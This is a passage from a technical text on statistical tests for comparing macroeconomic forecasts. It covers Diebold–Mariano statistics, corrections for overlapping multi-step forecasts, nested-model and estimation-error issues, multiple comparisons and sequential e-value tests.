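The MAE comparison depends on how closely the two models' errors move together. The MAEs in the example were 1.60 and 1.52, a difference of 0.08. With normal errors, the absolute errors have standard deviations of about 1.2 points. What matters is the standard deviation of their difference, which shrinks if both models miss the same quarters by similar amounts:

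| Correlation between the absolute errors | Standard deviation of the differential | DM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.4 |
| 0.98 | 0.24 | 2.9 |

The same 5 percent gain can be noise or strong evidence, and a table of relative MAEs doesn't show which.

If one quarter's differential $x$ is far larger in magnitude than all the others, the DM statistic is close to ±1 however large $x$ is, because the mean is about $x/N$ and the standard error is about $|x|/N$. In the earlier comparison of a narrow and a wide density, where 2020Q2 alone decided the result, the ALPL difference of −0.50 is very large, but the DM statistic is only −0.9. A large ALPL gap with a statistic near ±1 is therefore a reason to check whether a single quarter produced it.

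### Several quarters ahead

Loss differentials have the same overlap problem as PITs beyond one quarter ahead. Forecasts made in 2007Q4 for 2008Q4 and in 2008Q1 for 2009Q1 both miss the shocks of 2008Q2 to 2008Q4, so their errors are correlated, and the loss differentials usually are too. The variance in the test has to include these correlations:

$$\sigma^2 = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j \ge 1} \gamma_j$$

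where $\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differentials $j$ quarters apart. If the correlations at one, two and three quarters are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, this long-run variance is 3.4 times the ordinary one. The 80 forecasts carry as much information as about 24 independent ones, and the statistic of 1.1 in the example falls to 0.6.

Diebold and Mariano originally recommended summing only the sample covariances up to lag $h-1$. This can produce a negative variance, which leaves the test statistic undefined. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happens often for multi-step forecasts at sample sizes economists use. The common Bartlett estimator avoids the problem by weighting the covariance at lag $j$ by $1 - j/M$, where $M$ is the bandwidth. But a small $M$ leaves out much of the correlation.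 In the example, $M = 4$ gives a multiple of 2.4 instead of 3.4.

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a simple correction in 1997, which multiplies the original statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/N}{N}}$$

and compares the result with a Student *t* distribution with $N-1$ degrees of freedom. With 80 forecasts, the factor is 0.99 one quarter ahead, 0.96 at four quarters and 0.91 at eight, and the 5 percent critical value rises from 1.96 to 1.99. This helps, but not enough at long horizons.

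The remaining problem is that the usual theory treats $\hat\sigma$ as if it were the true value, when an estimate from 80 correlated observations is very noisy. Fixed-smoothing methods use a larger bandwidth, which captures more of the correlation, and critical values that allow for the extra noise. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, an R package for these tests, use $M = 1.3\sqrt{N}$, rounded up. With $b = M/N$, the 5 percent critical value is

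$$1.96 + 2.9694\,b + 0.4160\,b^2 - 0.5324\,b^3$$

For 80 forecasts, $M$ is 12 and the critical value is 2.41. An alternative method estimates the variance from a few cosine-weighted sums of the differentials. With 80 forecasts, it uses seven sums and a *t* distribution with seven degrees of freedom, which gives a critical value of 2.36.

Shin and Schor simulated pairs of forecasts with equal expected squared errors, so a 5 percent test should reject in 5 percent of samples. With 75 forecasts, the rejection rates in their harder design were:

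| Method | *h* = 1 | *h* = 3 | *h* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| With the 1997 correction | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Large bandwidth, normal critical values | 9.9% | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| Large bandwidth, fixed-smoothing critical values | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Cosine estimator | 5.2% | 4.1% | 4.5% |

Using the larger bandwidth without the new critical values makes the test worse at short horizons. With both changes, the test is reliable at all three horizons. It also doesn't lose power when each test's critical value is set to reject exactly 5 percent of the time under the null. But power is low for every method in this design. With 75 one-step-ahead forecasts, the fixed-smoothing test detected a real difference in 12.7 percent of samples and the original test in 8.6 percent.

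The choice of test can also change the conclusion about real forecasts. Shin and Schor compare the Survey of Professional Forecasters' prediction of current-quarter output growth with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original statistic is 2.79, the corrected one is 2.76, and a Bartlett version with a small bandwidth is 2.24, all significant at 5 percent by their usual critical values. The fixed-smoothing Bartlett statistic is almost the same as the last of these, at 2.26, but its critical value is 2.64, so it is not significant. Over the 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016, the original statistic is 4.85, and the fixed-smoothing tests also reject equal accuracy. The survey therefore very probably beats the no-change forecast, but the last ten years of the sample are too short to establish this on their own.

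### Equal accuracy with which parameters?

A model's forecasts, unlike a survey panel's, depend on estimated coefficients, so "equally accurate" has two meanings for models.

The null hypothesis of equal accuracy can refer to forecasts made with the true parameters or with estimated ones. With the true parameters, if past interest rates don't help to predict growth, a VAR gives them a weight of zero and forecasts growth exactly as well as the autoregression. With parameters estimated from the amount of data forecasters actually have, a VAR with useless predictors is less accurate than the autoregression, because estimating the extra coefficients adds error. The two are then equally accurate only if the extra predictors help just enough to offset that error.

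These hypotheses can lead to opposite conclusions. The earlier VAR, for example, had useful predictors but needed about 100 quarters of data to outperform an autoregression. An economist studying whether rates contain information about growth wants to test accuracy at the true parameters, while a central bank choosing a model for next quarter cares about accuracy with estimated ones.

### West's result

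Kenneth West worked out the theory for true parameters in 1996, for models where neither is a special case of the other. As Clark and McCracken explain it, the average loss differential has one part that would be there even with the true parameters and another that comes from estimating them. The variance in the test then has three terms:

$$\Omega = S_{ff} + 2\lambda\, F B S_{fh}' + 2\lambda\, F B S_{hh} B' F', \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{\ln(1+\pi)}{\pi}$$

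This is the formula for an expanding window. $S_{ff}$ is the long-run variance of the differentials at the true parameters, which is all that the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test uses. $B S_{hh} B'$ measures the uncertainty of the estimated parameters, and $S_{fh}$ measures their covariance with the differentials. The vector $F$ gives the effect of a small change in the parameters on the expected differential. $\pi$ is the number of forecasts divided by the size of the first estimation sample. With 80 forecasts after an initial 80 quarters, $\lambda$ is 0.31, and with 40 forecasts after an initial 160 quarters it is 0.11.

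The ordinary test is valid when the last two terms vanish or cancel. They vanish if the evaluation sample is short compared with the first estimation sample, since $\lambda$ is then close to zero. They also vanish if $F$ is zero, which happens when the economist estimates and scores the models with the same loss, for example by using least squares and squared error. $F$ is zero in that case because a small change in the parameters has no first-order effect on a loss at its minimum.

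The estimation method that matches MAE is least absolute deviations, which picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute errors. The median minimizes expected absolute error, so if a forecast is the conditional median, a small change in it has no first-order effect on that expected error. Estimation error therefore drops out for MAE even with least squares, provided the equation is correctly specified and the shocks are symmetric. If shocks are skewed toward recessions, it generally doesn't drop out, and the economist needs the full formula. The absolute error has a kink at zero, but McCracken showed in 2000 that only the expected loss has to be smooth.

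The same reasoning applies to one-quarter-ahead log scores. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that maximize the sum of log densities, so the model is estimated and evaluated by the same criterion. For a Bayesian model, this holds approximately in long samples, where the data outweigh the prior.

### When one model contains the other

West's theory does not cover the most common comparison in macroeconomics, a VAR against an autoregression. These models are nested because the VAR contains the autoregression as a special case. If the VAR's extra coefficients are truly zero, the two models make identical forecasts at the true parameters. Every loss differential is then zero, and so is its variance, which makes the test statistic zero divided by zero.

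With estimated parameters the differentials aren't exactly zero, but they consist of estimation noise that fades as the sample grows. The statistic then has a distribution of its own, generally not normal. For squared errors, a little algebra shows where its centre lies. With errors $e_1$ from the autoregression and $e_2$ from the VAR,

$$e_1^2 - e_2^2 = 2e_1(e_1 - e_2) - (e_1 - e_2)^2$$

If the extra predictors are useless, $e_1 - e_2$ is noise in the VAR's forecast, unrelated to the coming shock, so the first term on the right averages about zero. The last term is never positive, so the VAR looks worse on average than it would at the true parameters, and a test that compares the statistic with a normal distribution will rarely show that it is better. "Encompassing" tests leave out the last term and use only $e_1(e_1 - e_2)$.

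Clark and McCracken derived the distributions for nested models in 2001 and 2005, but only for linear regressions with direct forecasts. Four quarters ahead, an iterated forecast is already a fourth-order polynomial in the coefficients, so the difference in squared errors is of eighth order. By their 2013 survey, nobody had worked that case out. They use a bootstrap there instead:

1. Estimate an autoregression for each variable on the full sample.
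2. Resample its errors and build an artificial history in which the autoregressions are true.
3. Run the whole forecasting exercise on that history, with both models.
4. Repeat 499 times and read the critical value from the resulting test statistics.

In one set of Clark and McCracken's simulations, with 80 quarters for the first estimation and 80 for evaluation, a bootstrapped 10 percent test based on squared errors rejected in 9.2 to 12.6 percent of samples, close to the intended 10 percent. Computing time is a problem for density forecasts. With 80 origins, step 4 needs about 40,000 estimations of each model, which would take about four weeks per model on one processor if each estimation takes a minute of MCMC. Clark and McCracken didn't attempt the bootstrap for log scores.

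Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, instead avoid the zero-over-zero problem by adding a random perturbation to both the numerator and the denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic. Their tests allow different estimation schemes and loss functions, and don't require the economist to check first whether the models overlap.

### Giacomini and White's short window

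Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, changed the hypothesis to one about the accuracy of the forecasts as made, including estimation error. Their theory assumes that the number of forecasts grows without limit while the estimation window keeps a fixed, short length, so the estimation error never disappears. The differentials therefore keep a positive variance even if the models are nested, and normal critical values apply. The theory allows almost any estimation method, including Bayesian ones. Amisano and Giacomini based their log-score test on it.

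The argument doesn't hold for an expanding window, because the parameter estimates become more precise with every quarter, so the differentials from 2020 don't have the same distribution as those from 1985. If the models are nested and the extra predictors are useless, the differentials shrink toward zero. Clark and McCracken wrote in 2013 that no test of equal accuracy with estimated parameters had a theoretical justification for expanding-window VAR forecasts. Their 2011 bootstrap does allow an expanding window, but only for linear regressions with direct forecasts. The theory is simplest for short rolling windows, which often give worse forecasts.

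Later work questions the theory even in the setting it was designed for. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: A Comment* (2019) reports an example in which the model's parameters come from a fixed window and the test statistic grows without limit even though the null is true. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020), a published note, makes the same point. To see how this can happen, suppose growth has a mean of $c$ and a variance of 1, one forecaster always predicts zero, and the other always predicts the average of the first $R$ quarters. If $c^2 = 1/R$, both have the same expected squared error before anyone sees the data. But once estimated, the average is a fixed number that is probably a bit better or worse than expected, and that difference affects every later forecast. The test therefore becomes more likely to reject as the economist scores more forecasts.

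### Zhu and Timmermann's objection

Giacomini and White's main hypothesis is conditional. It says that at every date, given what the forecaster knows, the two expected losses are equal. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that this can't be true of estimated models. For squared errors and forecasts $f_1$ and $f_2$,

$$(y - f_1)^2 - (y - f_2)^2 = (f_1 - f_2)(f_1 + f_2 - 2y)$$

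The forecasts are known in advance, so the expected score difference is zero only if they are identical or the expected outcome lies halfway between them. If the models predict growth of 2 and 3 percent, expected growth must be 2.5 percent. This has to hold every quarter, so expected growth would have to depend on the estimation errors in both forecasts. The condition is the same for absolute errors if the outcome's density is symmetric and single-peaked.

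The expected losses can still be equal on average over time, which is what most users of the test want to test. But then the loss differentials are correlated over time, even for one-quarter-ahead forecasts. Two forecasts made ten quarters apart with 40-quarter rolling windows share 30 quarters of estimation data, and so much of their estimation error. The simple version of Giacomini and White's statistic does not correct for this correlation. In simulations with strongly skewed shocks, 100 forecasts and a 30-observation window, a 5 percent test rejected a true null in 10.3 percent of samples. A version with a standard correction for autocorrelation rejected in 11.8 percent.

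Zhu and Timmermann recommend cutting the differentials into a few blocks and running a *t*-test on the block averages, which rejected in 5.1 percent of samples. The test doesn't require an estimate of the long-run variance, but it needs a lot of data to detect a difference. With two blocks, the critical value is 12.7. In Shin and Schor's simulations with 1,000 one-step-ahead forecasts, the two-block test detected a real difference in 19 percent of samples, against 81 percent for the fixed-smoothing test.

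For the expanding window they construct a case where the null is true on average. The outcome is pure noise with a mean of zero. One forecast is the average of all $t$ past observations, and the other is simply $1/\sqrt{t}$. Both have an expected squared error of $1 + 1/t$. Using the simple statistic and the normal critical value of 1.96, a 5 percent test gives these results in large samples:

| Share of the data in the first estimation sample | Actual rejection rate | Correct critical value |
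|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24.7% | 3.99 |
| 20% | 20.3% | 3.39 |
| 50% | 15.8% | 2.70 |
| 80% | 8.9% | 2.24 |
| 95% | 6.2% | 2.06 |

The example is artificial, since forecasters don't use $1/\sqrt{t}$ to predict GDP growth, and it doesn't show how inaccurate normal critical values would be in a particular comparison of VARs. But it proves that they aren't reliable in general. It also counts against the earlier advice to start scoring early, because the distortion is largest when the first estimation sample is short.

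### How the tests behave in realistic samples

Clark and McCracken simulated data that resemble US growth, inflation and the three-month Treasury bill rate. The true model was either an autoregression with four lags for each variable or a VAR with four lags. They ran an expanding-window evaluation on each of 2,000 simulated histories, starting with 80 quarters, and tested at the 10 percent level whether the VAR beat the autoregressions.

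When the autoregressions were the true models and there were 120 quarters to score, the log-score test with normal critical values rejected in 0.1 to 3.2 percent of samples, depending on the variable and horizon. The corresponding test for squared errors rejected in 0.0 to 3.8 percent. The VAR forecasts are worse here, so a test of accuracy with estimated parameters that checks whether they are better should reject less than 10 percent of the time.

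When the VAR was true, the tests gave very different answers. These are the rejection rates for inflation with 80 quarters to score:

| Test | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Squared errors, bootstrapped critical values | 84.1% | 53.1% |
| Squared errors, normal critical values | 29.4% | 20.2% |
| Log scores, normal critical values | 28.5% | 22.7% |

The bootstrap tests accuracy at the true parameters, and it usually detected that the other variables help to predict inflation. But the log-score test found the VAR's densities significantly better in 28.5 percent of samples. Part of the gap between the two tests is appropriate, because a true VAR estimated on 80 to 160 quarters gains less over the autoregression than it would with known coefficients. The rest comes from the low power of a short evaluation sample, and the simulations don't show how much each cause contributes.

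Clark and McCracken also did not check whether the test rejects too often when models with estimated parameters are exactly equally accurate, because they found no easy way to construct such a case for a VAR. They call their results only "weakly suggestive" that these tests behave as desired. Their simulated shocks were normal with constant variances, which are easier conditions for a log-score test than data that include 2008 or 2020.

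### Many comparisons at once

A study with 20 series and four horizons runs 80 tests for each model. If the model and the benchmark were equally good everywhere, about four of these tests would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 98 percent.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 80 tests, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 3.42. This protects against false findings but makes real ones harder to detect, especially because forecasts of related series at neighbouring horizons tend to be accurate or inaccurate together, so the 80 tests are far from independent.

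When there are many models rather than many series, economists often use the model confidence set, which Hansen and co-authors published in 2011. The procedure starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the economist drops the worst model and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. In large samples, the remaining models include the best one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. When the data are uninformative, most of the models remain, so a model's presence in the set is weak evidence that the model is accurate. The procedure doesn't need a benchmark model, but it uses the same loss differentials as the Diebold–Mariano test and so has the same difficulties with expanding windows.

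*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, by Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, replaces significance asterisks with confidence bands for the percentage gain over the benchmark. The bands are simultaneous, so they contain all the true gains in a chart at once with, say, 90 percent probability. To build them, the economist draws blocks of neighbouring quarters at random from the table of scores, joins them into an artificial sample and recomputes every gain. Drawing whole rows preserves the links between variables and horizons, and drawing blocks preserves some of the correlation over time. Repeating this gives a standard error for each gain. A single 90 percent interval extends 1.64 standard errors either way, while Bonferroni bands extend 2.50 for eight horizons and 2.87 for 24 combinations of variable and horizon.

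Their application is the comparison, described earlier, of BVARs with and without time-varying parameters and stochastic volatility. They score mean forecasts by squared error. They score density forecasts by the CRPS for single variables and by the energy score, a multivariate version of the CRPS, for several variables together.

| Comparison | Gain, mean forecasts (90% band) | Gain, densities (90% band) |
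|---|---|---|
| All variables and horizons | 1.8% (−14.4 to 18) | 6.2% (−2.3 to 14.7) |
| All variables, one quarter ahead | 13.4% (0.3 to 26.5) | about 15% (5.6 to 23.8) |
| GDP growth, one quarter ahead | 5.4% (−12 to 22.7) | 4.9% (−3.9 to 13.7) |
| Federal funds rate, one quarter ahead | 32.2% (11.1 to 53.2) | 33.2% (16.3 to 50.2) |

The overall gains of about 1.8 percent for mean forecasts and 6.2 percent for densities are both compatible with no gain. For mean forecasts, a loss of 14 percent and a gain of 18 percent are also compatible with the data. A p-value would show only that the gains are not significant, which readers easily mistake for no difference. The clear gains are at short horizons, especially for the interest rate, and a single average would have hidden them.

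In simulations, the bands were too narrow when scores were strongly correlated over time and the sample had only 100 observations, so the study recommends the wider Bonferroni version for time series. The application also uses rolling windows of 120 quarters, so it avoids the hard case. Applying the same bootstrap to log scores gives bands for ALPL differences.

### Testing again every quarter

A p-value is calculated as if the economist had fixed the length of the evaluation sample in advance. But central bank forecasters check their models whenever new data arrive. Someone who runs a 5 percent test at ten evenly spaced points in a sample, and stops at the first rejection, will reject a true null about 19 percent of the time.

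Sequential tests allow for this by using e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, that averages at most one if the null is true. It works like the payoff from a fair one-dollar bet against the null, and multiplying the e-values from successive periods is like reinvesting the winnings. If the null is true, the probability that this running product ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, so the economist can check it every quarter and reject the null as soon as it reaches 20.

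*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* applies this to monthly inflation densities for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. It tests the null that a model's densities are calibrated, as measured by the PITs described earlier, rather than the null that two models are equally accurate. The BVARs tended to be overconfident, with pronounced failures during the financial crisis in the United States and the post-pandemic inflation in the euro area. Simple autoregressions were generally satisfactory. For longer horizons, the method keeps $h$ separate products, one for each set of non-overlapping forecasts, and averages the highest value each has reached. The threshold must then be multiplied by $e \ln h$, which raises it from 20 to about 135 for forecasts twelve months ahead.

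One-quarter-ahead log scores provide an e-value directly. If the benchmark's density $p_B$ is correct, the expected ratio of another model's density to it is

$$\int \frac{p_A(y)}{p_B(y)}\, p_B(y)\, dy = \int p_A(y)\, dy = 1$$

The running product of these ratios is the predictive Bayes factor. In the opening example it reaches 55 after 80 quarters, which is above 20, so the economist can reject the hypothesis that the benchmark's densities are exactly right. The Diebold–Mariano statistic for the same scores is only 1.1. These results are consistent because the benchmark can be wrong without being further from the truth, on average, than its competitor.

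### Forecasts or models

Many of these difficulties come from using the test for a purpose its inventors didn't intend. Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, writes that he and Mariano meant it for comparing forecasts, not models. Given two series of forecasts, such as a survey's and a central bank's, one can directly check the assumption that the loss differential is stable, and there are no parameters to account for. For comparing models, Diebold holds that tests on the full sample are simpler and more compelling than re-creating the forecasts each model would have made in the past. To learn whether interest rates help to predict growth, for example, one can test their coefficients in a regression on all the data.

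Hansen and Timmermann (2015) reply in a comment that the test would have had limited success if it had applied only to judgmental forecasts, because there are few of them. Zhu and Timmermann note that out-of-sample tests can have substantially less power than full-sample ones, but are less prone to data mining and show how a model's performance changes over time. Diebold's argument seems right for testing whether a predictor matters at all. It is less persuasive for a forecaster who must choose between two estimated models, since a full-sample test of the coefficients doesn't show whether the gain outweighs the estimation error.

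Most applied studies run the test anyway and add a caveat. In the expanding-window comparison of volatility models mentioned earlier, Ferreira and colleagues use Giacomini and White's test and call the p-values "only indicative" because they estimate the models recursively. Clark and McCracken noted this practice in 2013. Readers can't tell from the caveat how far off the p-values might be.

As a rough guide from the simulations and examples above, a VAR that beats the autoregression it nests on normal critical values has probably passed a demanding test, since tests using those values rarely favoured the larger model in Clark and McCracken's results. For two models that aren't nested, a statistic of 2 in an expanding-window evaluation is weak evidence, because the correct critical value could be 2.4 after allowing only for the noisy variance estimate, and 2.7 or more in a case like Zhu and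 Timmermann's. A statistic above 4 would exceed every critical value in their table. If a study reports the differential's mean, standard error and bandwidth, and not only asterisks, readers can apply whichever critical value they trust.
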